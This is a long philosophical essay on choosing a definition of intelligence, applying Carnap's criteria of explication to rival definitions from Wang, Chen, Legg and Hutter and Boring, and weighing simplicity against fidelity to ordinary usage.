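# Simplicity and fidelity to ordinary usage in choosing a definition of intelligence

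## What is being chosen when someone chooses a definition of intelligence?

Intelligence has no standard definition. Dictionary editors, psychologists and computer scientists offer many, which differ in length, wording and what they count as intelligent. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy: 18 from reference works and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from researchers in artificial intelligence. One encyclopedia in the collection defines intelligence only as "the ability to adapt to the environment", while another lists nine separate abilities.

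People who compare definitions of intelligence usually judge them by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970): similarity to the ordinary concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Similarity, also called fidelity to ordinary usage, often conflicts with simplicity. A short definition tends to include things that nobody would call intelligent, and a definition that follows usage closely tends to be long.

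### Dictionary definitions and working definitions

A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word. Its author can check it against surveys or samples of speech, and it is wrong if people use the word differently. A working definition is a proposal for how to use the word in a piece of research. The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), explains the difference using the phrase "artificial intelligence". By current usage, artificial intelligence is whatever AI researchers have been doing. That is enough for a journal editor deciding whether a submission is within scope, but not for a team deciding what to build, because AI researchers have been doing many different things and the team needs to know which of them to aim at.

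The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates descriptive definitions, which have to fit existing usage, from stipulative ones, which assign a meaning. Its example of a stipulation is the invented word "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Because the word is new, nobody can object that people use it differently. A working definition of intelligence falls between the two kinds. Its author takes a word that people have used for centuries, keeps the central uses and stipulates the rest. A counterexample from ordinary speech is therefore a serious objection only if it belongs to those central uses.

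### Explication, and the case of fish

Carnap called this procedure explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. The everyday concept is the explicandum, and its replacement is the explicatum. He described the method in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) because he needed it for the word "probability". For intelligence, the explicandum is the ordinary concept people use when they remark on a clever child, and every working definition is a proposed explicatum.

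An explicatum is called satisfactory or unsatisfactory, rather than true or false, because the concept it replaces is inexact. Carnap compared explication with ordinary problems in arithmetic. The problem of finding the product of 3 and 5 is stated exactly, so an answer is right or wrong, but the search for an exact concept of intelligence starts from a concept with blurred edges. If ordinary speakers are undecided about whether an ant colony is intelligent, their usage can't show whether an explicatum classifies it correctly. Carnap wrote that for such problems "the question whether the solution is right or wrong makes no good sense", a remark that Chen (2026) takes as a starting point in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. One can still ask whether a proposal serves its purpose, and whether it does so better than its rivals. Legg and Hutter reach much the same view without using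 Carnap's method. They doubt that any definition is objectively the correct one, but find some clearly more concise, precise and general than others.

How good a definition is depends on its purpose. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out that a single explicandum can have several adequate explicata, and that each has to be assessed by its role in a theory. Wang wants a definition that can guide the building of an intelligent system. Chen wants one that allows fair comparisons between people and machines. These purposes overlap, but a definition could serve one well and the other badly.

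Carnap also insisted that before replacing a concept, one should make clear which concept it is by giving examples of the uses one has in mind and of those one does not. He thought philosophers often skipped this step. Someone might use "salt" to mean the stuff in the kitchen and not the chemist's much wider class, and sodium chloride is then a good candidate for the explicatum. The step mattered for probability, where Carnap found that theorists who attacked each other's definitions were often explicating different concepts. Some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, others meant an event's long-run frequency, and he thought no broader concept covered both. Arguments about intelligence may sometimes have the same cause, if one party means what a person can already do and the other means how readily that person learns.

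Carnap's standard example of a successful explication comes from zoology. In everyday speech "fish" used to cover more or less any animal that lives in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called "Piscis" to distinguish the two. Brun defines Piscis, in simplified form, as "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales, dolphins and seals. By Carnap's own account, the old and new concepts do not even roughly coincide. Zoologists accepted this because Piscis "promised to be much more fruitful than any concept more similar to Fish" (quoted in Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*). Whales breathe air and suckle their young, so few general statements about the bodies of trout and herring would hold for a class that also included whales. Dutilh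 Novaes and Reck go further than Carnap and argue that a fruitful new concept has to differ somewhere from the one it replaces, since a perfect match could not teach anyone anything new.

The scientific concept of fish did not make the older one a mistake. Brun remarks that the older concept suits fishmongers perfectly well, and the Oxford English Dictionary still records the popular sense of the word beside the scientific one. The scientific concept is an explicatum that can itself become the explicandum of a later explication. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, it covers jawless, cartilaginous and bony fishes, and biology offers little or no reason to group just those together.

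A more recent case kept far more of the old usage. Astronomers had found several objects that resembled the nine known planets, but they had no binding definition for deciding whether these were planets too. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet is a celestial body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Eight of the nine planets kept their status and Pluto lost it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats the ruling as a simple and largely unproblematic explication. The ruling shows that greater exactness need not reduce similarity to the old usage as much as it did with fish.

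Some philosophers have rejected this procedure entirely. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that answering a question about an everyday concept by supplying a scientific one is merely "to change the subject". Carnap replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, that many of these questions arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so replacing them with clearer ones is an improvement. For intelligence, this reply is convincing when a researcher asks something like which of two systems learns more from the same experience. It is less convincing when someone wants to know what people have meant by "intelligent" all along, since that calls for a dictionary definition.

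### The four criteria

Carnap's first requirement for replacing a concept with a more exact one is similarity. The new concept should be usable in most of the cases where people have used the old one, although he allowed considerable differences. Wang's test case for intelligence is the average human being. The word began as a name for a human mental capacity, so a definition that does not apply to a normal person is about something else, however good it may be in other ways.

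The next criterion, exactness, is how clearly a definition settles what falls under it. Chen's example of an inexact definition is the Cambridge Dictionary's entry, which mentions the ability "to understand and learn well". Scientists have no agreed definition of understanding, and learning well might mean different things for a person and a machine. If intelligence comes in degrees, as Wang thinks it does, the definition should still give some guidance on how to determine the degree.

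A concept is more fruitful the more laws, theorems, tests or research results it helps produce. Physicists can do little with "warm" and "hot", but temperature, the quantitative concept that replaced them, occurs in many laws. A quantitative concept can still be unfruitful. Carnap recalled cases in psychology in which researchers defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, failed to find the laws they expected between its values and anything else, and finally discarded it.

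Simplicity, which Carnap ranked below the other three, depends on how little is needed to state the definition and the laws that use the concept. For example, the ruling on planets would give a simpler definition without its third condition, and any nearly round body in orbit around the Sun would be a planet. Pluto would be a planet again, but so would Eris and several other small bodies that people don't ordinarily call planets.

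All four criteria are matters of degree, and a definition can do well on one while doing badly on another. Wang, who applied the criteria to defining intelligence, describes the choice as a compromise, something like a weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights. His shorter page *Working Definition* explains why a compromise is hard to avoid. Words in natural language are hard to define, so a simpler and more exact definition is often further from the word's ordinary meaning. But a theory that used the word exactly as people use it in everyday life would be too uncertain to be fruitful.

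Chen, who applied the same criteria in January 2026, adds a minimum standard: a definition that is seriously deficient on any one of the four is inadequate. This is stricter than a weighted sum, under which great simplicity could make up for a complete lack of similarity. In practice, Wang doesn't allow that either, since he rules out any definition that fails to apply to ordinary people.

### Six candidates and one conflict

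Chen compares six definitions, and between them they cover most of the serious proposals:

- On the test-score definition, which the psychologist Edwin Boring put forward in 1923, intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure.
- On the problem-solving definition it is the ability to solve complex problems, or "hard problems" in the wording of the computer scientist Marvin Minsky.
- A reward-based definition makes it the ability to achieve goals, with the goals expressed as a reward to be maximised; Legg and Hutter's version speaks of goals "in a wide range of environments".
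- An adaptation-based definition makes it the capacity to adjust to an environment through experience, and Wang adds that the system must do so with insufficient knowledge and resources.
- If intelligence is learning efficiency, what counts is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience, and not how much it already knows.
- If intelligence is prediction, the more intelligent system is the one that better anticipates what will happen.

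Wang argues for defining intelligence as adaptation, while Chen argues for an extended form of the prediction definition, which adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions. Both apply Carnap's criteria, and each ends up preferring their own definition, which suggests that the criteria leave a good deal to the judgment of the person applying them.

Ordinary usage does rule out some definitions. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres. This definition is short, and anyone with a stopwatch could apply it to every case. It would still be a bad definition, because intelligence in the ordinary sense has nothing to do with running fast.

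Few real proposals fail so plainly. Another of Chen's examples, which defines intelligence as the speed of solving 1,000 mathematical equations, is closer to the difficult cases. This definition is just as simple and exact, and it at least picks out something mental. But a conventional arithmetic program would beat every mathematician by this measure, and Wang observes that most people do not regard such a program as intelligent.

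The Columbia Encyclopedia's entry, which Legg and Hutter include in their collection, has the opposite problem. It covers almost everything people ordinarily mean by intelligence: calculating, reasoning, perceiving relationships and analogies, learning quickly, remembering, using language fluently, classifying, generalising and adjusting to new situations. But it gives no way to rank a good reasoner who speaks haltingly against a fluent speaker who reasons poorly. A researcher who wanted to use it would first have to explain nine abilities and decide how much each counts.

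## What makes one definition simpler than another?

Carnap proposed measuring a concept's simplicity first by the form of its definition, and second by the form of the laws that connect it with other concepts. Not every explicatum has a definition in the strict sense, and Brun takes the first measure to cover whatever rules people follow in using the concept.

A simpler definition can lead to more complicated laws. The popular definition of a fish, "animal that lives in the sea", is simpler than the zoologists' definition, but laws that used it would need exceptions for whales, dolphins and seals. Someone who proposes a new definition of intelligence can usually judge only how simple the definition itself is, because any laws that use it come later.

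### Elegance, parsimony and free parameters

Philosophers of science also distinguish elegance from parsimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, elegance is how few and how concise a theory's basic principles are, and parsimony is how few kinds of thing the theory assumes to exist. Improving one often worsens the other. For example, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbits of the known planets by assuming that there was another planet, Neptune, which nobody had yet seen. This kept the laws of celestial mechanics as short as before but added an object to the theory.

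How simple a definition is depends on how we divide the world into kinds. If a newly found particle is made of familiar smaller particles in a new arrangement, it is unclear whether it is a new kind of thing. It is similarly unclear whether reward is a single kind of thing. Chen reports an objection that appetite and the desire for sleep coexist and that neither can replace the other. If they are two kinds of reward, a definition that mentions "reward" assumes more than it seems to.

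Statisticians usually count free parameters instead, which are the numbers a theory leaves unspecified. A straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*, has two, and a parabola, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², has three. This count is separate from parsimony. A model with circular orbits has fewer parameters than one with elliptical orbits, even though both contain the same planets. In a definition of intelligence, the free parameters are mostly weights. The Columbia Encyclopedia's list of abilities, for example, leaves nine weights unspecified.

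### How much is in "what the tests test"?

The test-score definition is a good case for trying out these measures because it is so short. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." He admitted that this was narrow, and would have preferred psychologists to use a more technical word, since people ordinarily mean much more by "intelligence". But he thought a rigorous discussion of the tests had to start from this definition.

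Boring's definition has six words, and most of its content is in the word "tests". The intelligence tests he had in mind, such as those the US Army used, were batteries of smaller tests, each of which seemed to call on a special ability like arithmetic or a grasp of verbal relations. Results on the small tests agreed only moderately with one another, but results on whole batteries agreed better. Psychologists explained this by supposing that every small test draws on both a special ability and a common factor, and that the common factor is intelligence. Much like Neptune before it was observed, the common factor is one unseen thing that accounts for a whole pattern of observations.

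To get from the scores to the common factor, one has to assume that the special abilities cancel out. Suppose a person's result on each subtest is the common factor *g* plus a special ability *s*. The average over *n* subtests is then

*g* + (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

If the special abilities are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, then with *n* subtests the spread of the second term is 1/√*n* of the spread of a single special ability. With ten subtests, that is almost a third. If fast readers do better on several subtests, the special abilities are related, and adding more such subtests will not remove the effect of reading speed.

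The tests also have time limits. Boring compared intelligence to power in physics, which is the amount of work done in a given time, and accepted that slow but accurate people would score lower. He mentioned competent army surgeons who did badly.

Chen marks down the definition of intelligence as an IQ score on simplicity. An IQ score is a weighted average of subtest results, which he compares to scoring a decathlon, and the tester then adjusts it against other people's scores. To understand a score, a researcher has to know what each subtest measures, how much it counts and who the other people were. Chen says the definition also depends on three premises: that the special abilities cancel out, that the scoring is accurate and reflects the real world, and that the test surroundings do not affect the people taking it.

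The complaint about subtests, weights and norms seems right, but the complaint about premises is more doubtful. If intelligence simply is what the tests test, the score can't be an inaccurate measure of it, and the definition doesn't need the last two premises. They matter only to someone who uses the score as evidence of something else. Boring's article allows both readings, because it begins with the capacity to do well in a test and then moves to the common factor behind the results. Chen also presents the premises as a failure of parsimony, but they are assumptions, not kinds of thing, so in the encyclopedia's terms their number counts against the definition's elegance.

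Boring's definition does better on Carnap's second measure. Boring ended by listing what psychologists could say about intelligence so defined: it develops mostly in childhood and little or not at all in adult life, and it is largely settled by the age of five. Whether or not later research supports these statements, they are very simple in form.

### Unpacking "goal", "reward", "environment" and "adapt"

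Chen gives high marks for simplicity to four of the other definitions, those based on problem solving, reward, adaptation and prediction. He says little about why, and gives reward and prediction only one sentence each. He calls problem solving simple because almost everyone understands it, which is a point about how familiar the words are. He doesn't unpack any of the four as he does the test-score definition, although his discussion of their other merits supplies most of what is needed to do so.

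A complete definition of intelligence that uses "goal" or "reward" would need clauses to settle several questions. It would have to specify whether rewards come from outside, like money, or arise inside the body, like relief from hunger, or both. It would also have to specify whether different rewards add up to a single number, and over what period to count them. Chen's example is the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have some marshmallows at once or wait and get more. The child who eats at once has gained more reward if the experimenter counts early, but the patient child has gained more if the experimenter counts after the wait. Neither count measures reward correctly for a child who dislikes marshmallows.

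Measured by the number of free parameters, a definition of intelligence as success across many environments is less simple than one based on an IQ test. It requires a list of environments and a weight for each, and Chen points out that nobody can list them all. An IQ test has only a handful of subtests to weight. The environment-based definition has fewer free parameters if one rule sets all the weights, as in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, which gives simpler environments more weight.

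"Adapt" has different meanings for animals and machines. An animal adapts when it moves into a state that is better for its survival or reproduction, but a computer program has no offspring. Chen suggests judging machines by whether the range of tasks they can do has grown. A system that learned to recognise faces in Japan and then also recognises them in Kenya has adapted. A definition meant to cover both animals and machines would therefore need either a more general notion or two clauses joined by "or".

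Chen recognizes nearly all these difficulties, but he counts them against exactness, similarity or fruitfulness rather than simplicity. As a result, the test-score definition loses marks for simplicity largely because psychologists have written down its details. Wang warns against defining intelligence through words such as "mind" or "thinking" without first defining those words, a task he considers no less complicated than defining intelligence. It would be fairer to make the candidates about equally exact before comparing how much detail each one needs.

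Spelling out the terms would make every definition on Chen's list longer, though probably not by the same amount. A general rule can specify what counts as reward and how to add it up. An IQ test has no such rule, because its designers chose the questions one at a time, so a full statement of the test-score definition would have to include them. Chen may well be right, then, that the reward-based definition is simpler than the test-score definition. His high mark for adaptation is less secure, since so much depends on how one defines "adapt".

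### Why length depends on vocabulary

Even with every detail filled in, counting words would not give a reliable measure. The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, explains why with two formulas:

- F(X) = 2X
- F(X) = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9)

If the only observations are at X = 1, 3, 4 and 9, both formulas fit them perfectly, because the long product is zero at those values. Almost everyone would choose the shorter formula and call it simpler. But anyone can introduce a single symbol for the longer one, which makes it as short as a formula can be. Harman argues that we can't dismiss the new symbol as a mere abbreviation, because there is no objective way to tell which expressions are abbreviations.

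The length of a definition also depends on which words a language has. English has the word "adapt" but no single word for adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. If a language had such a word, Wang's definition would be as short in that language as the plain adaptation-based definition is in English. Any language could even add a word for all of Boring's subtests, weights and norms, so any definition of intelligence can be one word long.

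The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an example with colours to show that how simple a definition seems can depend on the language it is written in. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. "Grue" seems complicated to an English speaker, but "green" would seem just as complicated to someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", because they would have to define it as grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise.

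The measured simplicity of a law also depends on vocabulary, so Carnap's second measure has the same problem. Harold Jeffreys proposed scoring a law's complexity by writing it as a differential equation and adding up its order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. Changing from metres to centimetres raises the coefficient in the law for a falling body from about 10 to about 1,000, which increases the score even though the law is no more complicated.

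Harman himself proposes measuring the work needed to use a hypothesis. For X = 7, the first formula gives 14 immediately. The second requires working out 14 + 6 × 4 × 3 × (−2), which is −130, and a new symbol does not save any of that work. Wang similarly values simple concepts because they are easier to use. This measure could reverse Chen's ranking. A psychologist with a printed test and a scoring table can find someone's IQ in an afternoon, but nobody could finish adding up a person's rewards over every possible environment.

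But the amount of work varies from person to person. Harman accepts this, and notes that multiplication becomes simpler for people once they know their tables. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that people call a thing simple when their own habits make it easy for them to grasp. A researcher who has spent years training programs to maximise reward will probably find "reward" a simple idea.

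### Two formal measures

Goodman tried to avoid the problem by ignoring the words and looking only at logical structure. A theory starts from undefined predicates, and Goodman assigned each set of them a number based on features like how many things a predicate relates. "Is intelligent" applies to one thing, and "is more intelligent than" relates two. Under his first method of calculation, two predicates that each relate two things generally had the value 6. *An improvement in the theory of simplicity* revised that method.

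The logician Patrick Suppes (1956), in *Nelson Goodman on the Concept of Logical Simplicity*, objected that in Goodman's system every predicate adds to a theory's complexity, even if it expresses nothing new. For example, a theory of intelligence might have "is at least as intelligent as" as its only undefined predicate. A second theory that also leaves "is exactly as intelligent as" undefined would count as more complex, although two people are exactly as intelligent as each other when each is at least as intelligent as the other. Suppes also showed that two interchangeable sets of predicates can differ in complexity by any amount. He thought Goodman had confused the simplicity of a structure with the simplicity of different ways of describing it.

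One later attempt to repair Goodman's theory is *A simplification of the theory of simplicity*, in which Richmond counts how many different structures a theory allows. *Technical notes on a theory of simplicity* credits his measure with ranking order relations more intuitively than Goodman's does, but finds technical difficulties in it too. A purely structural measure is of limited help in choosing a definition of intelligence, because very different predicates can have the same structure. "Green" and "grue" do, since both apply to one thing at a time, and so do "adapts well" and "runs fast".

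Description length, which comes from information theory, takes the opposite approach and counts symbols in a language that everyone agrees on. The complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The result still depends on the programming language, but only within limits. If *K*_A(*x*) and *K*_B(*x*) are the lengths for an object *x* in languages A and B, then

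|*K*_A(*x*) − *K*_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*

where *c* is a constant that depends on the two languages and not on *x*. The reason is that a program in one language can always run in the other if one puts a translator in front of it, and the translator has a fixed length. For very long descriptions the constant hardly matters, and this is the sense in which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls some measures of elegance "asymptotically independent" of language.

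Definitions of intelligence are short, so the constant can determine which one is simpler. Suppose one definition takes 300 bits in language A and another takes 340. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, the inequality allows the second to be shorter in language B. Also, nobody can write the program for a definition before settling what "adapt" or "reward" means in every case.

Definitions of intelligence sometimes refer to description length, but this is separate from how simple the definition itself is. For example, someone might define intelligence as skill in finding the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations. This definition is not especially simple, since a full statement of it would have to include a measure of how simple a hypothesis is. Boring's definition, by contrast, does not mention simple hypotheses. A simple definition also does not imply that intelligence is simple.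 Wang expects the processes behind intelligence to be complex, and hopes for a short definition from which many of intelligence's other features follow.

### Comparisons that do not depend on vocabulary

Some definitions can be compared without a numerical measure. If one definition consists of another plus an extra clause, and both use their words in the same way, the longer one is less simple. This remains true if both are translated clause by clause into another language, since the longer definition still contains the shorter one. By this test, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources is less simple than adaptation alone. Chen's extended definition is also less simple than prediction alone, and he accepts the loss of simplicity for the sake of the other criteria. A straight line is likewise simpler than a parabola, because it is a parabola with the parameter *c* set to zero.

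Suppes proposed conditions of this kind for any measure of complexity. One is that adding an undefined predicate without changing the axioms never makes a theory simpler. Another is that adding an axiom about the existing predicates never makes a theory more complex, because the axiom reduces the number of structures the theory allows, even though the theory takes longer to write down. So Wang added complexity when he brought knowledge and resources into his definition, but a researcher who discovers a law connecting them does not make his concept more complex.

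Chen uses this kind of comparison to rank adaptation above learning efficiency. He says the learning-efficiency definition assumes unlimited data and computing time and a constant rate of learning, none of which adaptation requires. The ranking holds if learning efficiency is a form of adaptation with extra premises, as he suggests here. But elsewhere he describes the two definitions as hard to reconcile, and if they are, neither is a special case of the other.

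In most pairs of definitions on his list, neither definition is just the other with a clause added. For example, a reward-based definition needs a way of adding up rewards, and an adaptation-based definition doesn't. But Wang's version of adaptation includes a condition about knowledge and resources that Legg and Hutter's definition lacks. Which of them is simpler therefore depends on how one spells out the terms and which terms one takes as basic.

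## How much of ordinary usage must a definition keep?

To find out how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence", psychologists have asked them, and philosophers have considered which remarks sound natural and which sound odd. The results are firm enough to rule out some definitions. They also show that speakers disagree, which limits how closely anyone can reasonably expect a definition to match ordinary usage.

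### What people count as intelligent

The best-known study is Sternberg's *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980), a Yale report of three experiments that he published in a journal the next year with Conway, Ketron and Bernstein. In the first, the researchers asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence or of its absence. In the second, experts on intelligence and laypeople rated such behaviours. In the third, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious characters and judged how intelligent each one was.

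The lay ratings fell into three groups: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence, which included admitting one's mistakes and being on time for appointments. The experts' view was similar but had no separate group for social competence. People also relied on these views when they judged the fictitious characters, so the lists seem to reflect how they apply the word.

The definition people write down on request may be a poorer guide to ordinary usage than the way they use the word. The psychologist Matzel (2024) asked students for a brief definition of intelligence each time he taught a university course, and collected 230 responses. By far the most common was some version of "how much knowledge a person has". He warns that his students may not be typical even of university students. If they applied their definition strictly, they would have to rank a slow-thinking adult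 with a good memory for facts above a quick child who had not yet learned much, which probably few of them would do.

Ideas of intelligence vary between societies. According to *On Human Intelligence*, Yang and Sternberg's 1997 study of Taiwanese Chinese conceptions of intelligence found five factors: a general cognitive factor like the common factor in Western tests, understanding other people, understanding oneself, knowing when to show one's intelligence, and knowing when to hide it. The Chewa of Zambia treat obedience and cooperation as central to intelligence. The Luo of Kenya have separate words for intelligence based on knowledge, respect, practice and initiative.

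In the Kenyan village of Usenge, more than 95% of children suffer from parasitic illnesses, and children treat themselves and others with herbal medicines. Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested how well the children knew these remedies and gave them conventional intelligence tests. Knowledge of the remedies did not correlate with abstract reasoning scores, and it correlated negatively with scores on a test of English vocabulary, which children learn at school. Many families there place little value on Western schooling, and some people refuse to take studious children as apprentices because they think such children have the wrong priorities.

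These findings fit a relativist account of the ordinary concept, in which calling someone smart means saying that they are better than most people at solving the intellectual problems the speaker thinks worth solving. Every society uses the same comparison with other people and the same idea of success, but the problems vary. A definition that names particular problems, such as those on a school test, can therefore match usage in some societies but not in all.

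### What researchers approve of

Researchers' opinions are more directly relevant to machines. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers from fields including machine learning, linguistics, cognitive science and neuroscience. The respondents agreed most on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria of intelligence. Only 29% considered the language systems of the time intelligent, and only about 16% had a research goal of developing intelligent systems.

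In an earlier survey, *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Monett and Lewis (2018) asked people to rate existing definitions. They received answers from 567 people, and more than half approved of Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Accounts of the survey give the share as either 56% or 58.6%.

It matters more that those people were judging a proposal for their own field. *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"* invited professionals from different sectors to give their opinions, in order to arrive at a unified message about the goal and definition of AI. Their approval is some evidence that the definition is fruitful, or at least that they expect it to be. It is weak evidence that the definition is similar to the ordinary concept, because someone can think a definition useful for research and still admit that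 most speakers use the word differently. Crosby and Shevlin take roughly this position in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*. They think Wang's definition captures many key components of intelligence, but that giving success at tasks a slightly larger role would bring it closer to how we use the word for animals and human experts.

### Competence or aptitude?

Hand (2007) argues in *The concept of intelligence* that a definition fails to describe the ordinary word if it makes nonsense of opinions that ordinary speakers find intelligible. For example, many people believe that intelligence tests do not measure intelligence. They may be wrong, but they are not contradicting themselves, as they would be if "intelligence" meant whatever the tests measure. The psychologist Cyril Burt's definition of intelligence as an innate ability fails in the same way, because it makes it incoherent to suggest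 that upbringing affects intelligence. Hand thinks the psychologists who used such definitions were adapting the concept to their own purposes, so he doesn't accuse them of error.

Hand argues mainly against the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who claimed in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that to do something intelligently is to do it well. Hand agrees with Ryle that people use their minds in practical activities without stopping to theorise. A chef slicing vegetables, for example, doesn't first plan each cut. But Ryle concluded that there are as many kinds of intelligence as activities, so that a boxer who fights well is clever at boxing. Hand objects that we can ask what a competent person is competent at, but it would be odd to ask what an intelligent person is intelligent at.

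Competence is also neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence. Nobody takes competence as a sign of intelligence if it came only after great difficulty and an abnormally long period of teaching. And a child's first attempts at calculus may show extraordinary intelligence before she properly understands it. Ryle's view would also make every beginner stupid, although not knowing how to play chess doesn't make anyone a stupid person.

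Hand concludes that intelligence is an aptitude for theorising. An aptitude concerns how easily a person acquires competences, and theorising means producing, evaluating and applying things like plans, explanations, arguments and stories. Just as musical people make rapid progress with any instrument they take up, intelligent people do so with any activity that depends heavily on theorising. He argues that a single test therefore cannot measure intelligence, because it records what someone can do on the day, not how hard it was to learn.

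Hand relies on his own sense of English and on experience of schools, not on surveys. His account fits judgments about beginners and slow learners well, but it fits Matzel's students badly and leaves out the social competence that shoppers and train passengers included in intelligence. He also admits that it doesn't sort everyone, because some people have a talent for history and none for mathematics, and he thinks placing them on a single scale of intelligence would be artificial.

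Whether a child is as intelligent as an adult depends on which of these standards one uses. A bright ten-year-old might learn calculus faster than her father could, so by Hand's standard she could be more intelligent than he is. Her father knows far more and can solve many problems that she can't, such as working out which of two mortgages is cheaper, so by the standard of Matzel's students he is more intelligent. Ordinary speech allows both judgments. We say that a child is cleverer than her parents, but also that she is very intelligent for her age, which suggests that adults are generally more intelligent than children.

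Intelligence testers avoid the question of whether a bright child is as intelligent as a bright adult by comparing each person with others of the same age. A ten-year-old and a forty-year-old who both score 120 rank equally high among people their own age, but they did not perform equally well. A definition that has to compare people of different ages can't avoid the question. Either answer will contradict something people ordinarily say, so neither is by itself a good objection to the definition.

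### Which uses are binding?

Wang argues that a working definition of intelligence must respect ordinary usage by applying to normal human beings and leaving room for intelligence that isn't human. People discuss the intelligence of animals, groups and possible extraterrestrials, and anyone who finds these discussions meaningful has already accepted that human intelligence is one case of something more general. But the definition may drop peripheral uses, such as when advertisers call a product "intelligent" to mean that it is better or more powerful.

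The requirement to allow for other kinds of intelligence rules out defining intelligence by a close resemblance to the human brain, which Wang compares to defining flight as flying like a bird. It also rules out defining intelligence as behaviour indistinguishable from a person's, because an extraterrestrial that had never met human beings would fail. Wang adds that a definition shouldn't cover everything, since people do not consider everything intelligent.

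By this rule, the test-score definition also has problems when applied to humans. Chen points out that it excludes infants and people who cannot take a test because they cannot read or have difficulty communicating. Some of them may be more intelligent than people who take the test and score badly.

Chen also challenges the definition with the Flynn effect, the rise in average test performance over the twentieth century. He gives estimates of 5 to 25 points per generation. If the rise is 15 points, a person who scored an average 100 a generation ago would score 85 by today's standards, and an average person from two generations ago would score 70. Hardly anyone believes that most of their grandparents' generation were that dull. This judgment is widespread and firm enough to count heavily against a definition that contradicts it.

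Wang's rule is harder to apply to social competence. Laypeople in Sternberg's study gave it a prominent place, so it is hardly peripheral in the way an advertiser's use is. Yet punctuality and a willingness to admit mistakes depend on human customs, and a definition that required them would exclude most animals and any extraterrestrial with different customs. Wang's second requirement is a reason to leave these traits out. His rule therefore reflects his purpose of finding a general concept, as well as the facts about usage. Someone who wanted a definition for choosing apprentices in Usenge would have good reason to keep more of the social traits.

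### Does a new concept change the subject?

Strawson's objection, that explication changes the subject, applies even to a definition that respects all the central uses. He argued that philosophical problems about everyday concepts come from how those concepts work in everyday life, so a scientist who lays down rules for a different concept does not solve them. For example, a mother may wonder whether her son can be intelligent even though he learned to read late. If a researcher replies by calculating the boy's expected reward over a range of environments, the mother could fairly complain that this does not answer her question.

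Carnap compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but works less well than a special tool for some of them. A biologist who needs very thin slices of tissue, for example, uses a microtome. The comparison answers the view that scientists should keep to ordinary words, but it doesn't fully answer Strawson, who had no objection to special tools and denied only that they could do this particular job.

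In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine held that when we explicate an unclear expression, we pick out the functions that make it useful and find a clearer substitute that performs them. He denied that the substitute also has to capture a hidden meaning. Herman Cappelen argued in *Fixing Language* (2018) that people can go on discussing the same topic while the exact boundaries of a word change. For example, astronomers before and after the 2006 redefinition of "planet" were all talking about planets, although they would have listed different ones.

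Quine's reply gives a practical test, which is to ask what people use the word "intelligent" for. They use it to predict who will do well, to explain why someone did, to praise and criticise, and to decide whom to hire or teach. In Hand's example, a teacher who knows how quickly her pupils usually grasp new ideas can plan the pace of her lessons, and she will notice when a normally quick pupil is stuck and look for the cause. An exact definition that helped her do this would not have changed the subject in any way that mattered to her. But it might not help a parent who wanted to know whether the child deserved praise, and Strawson's objection still has force for such questions.

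### When usage moves

Another difficulty is that the standard itself may change. Wang recalls that people called the first computers, built in the 1940s, "giant electronic brains" because they could carry out many tasks that seemed to demand human intelligence. Once a computer can do such a task, people often stop thinking it needs intelligence, and AI researchers have a saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, quotes a similar remark by the computer scientist Bertram Raphael, who called AI a collective name for problems we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer.

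One explanation is that the word changes its meaning each time. Marvin Minsky accepted this in his short dialogue *Intelligence*, where he wrote that "intelligence" is our name for whichever of the mind's problem-solving processes we don't yet understand. He compared it to "the unexplored regions of Africa", which stop being unexplored as soon as somebody explores them. If this is right, a definition that matches today's usage will have to be replaced later, so there is little point in matching usage closely.

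But Minsky's account implies that if psychologists came to understand completely how people solve problems, nobody would be intelligent any more. That conflicts with Wang's requirement that the concept apply to normal human beings, and it sounds wrong. Learning how a chess champion chooses her moves might make us admire her less, but it would hardly persuade us that she was unintelligent.

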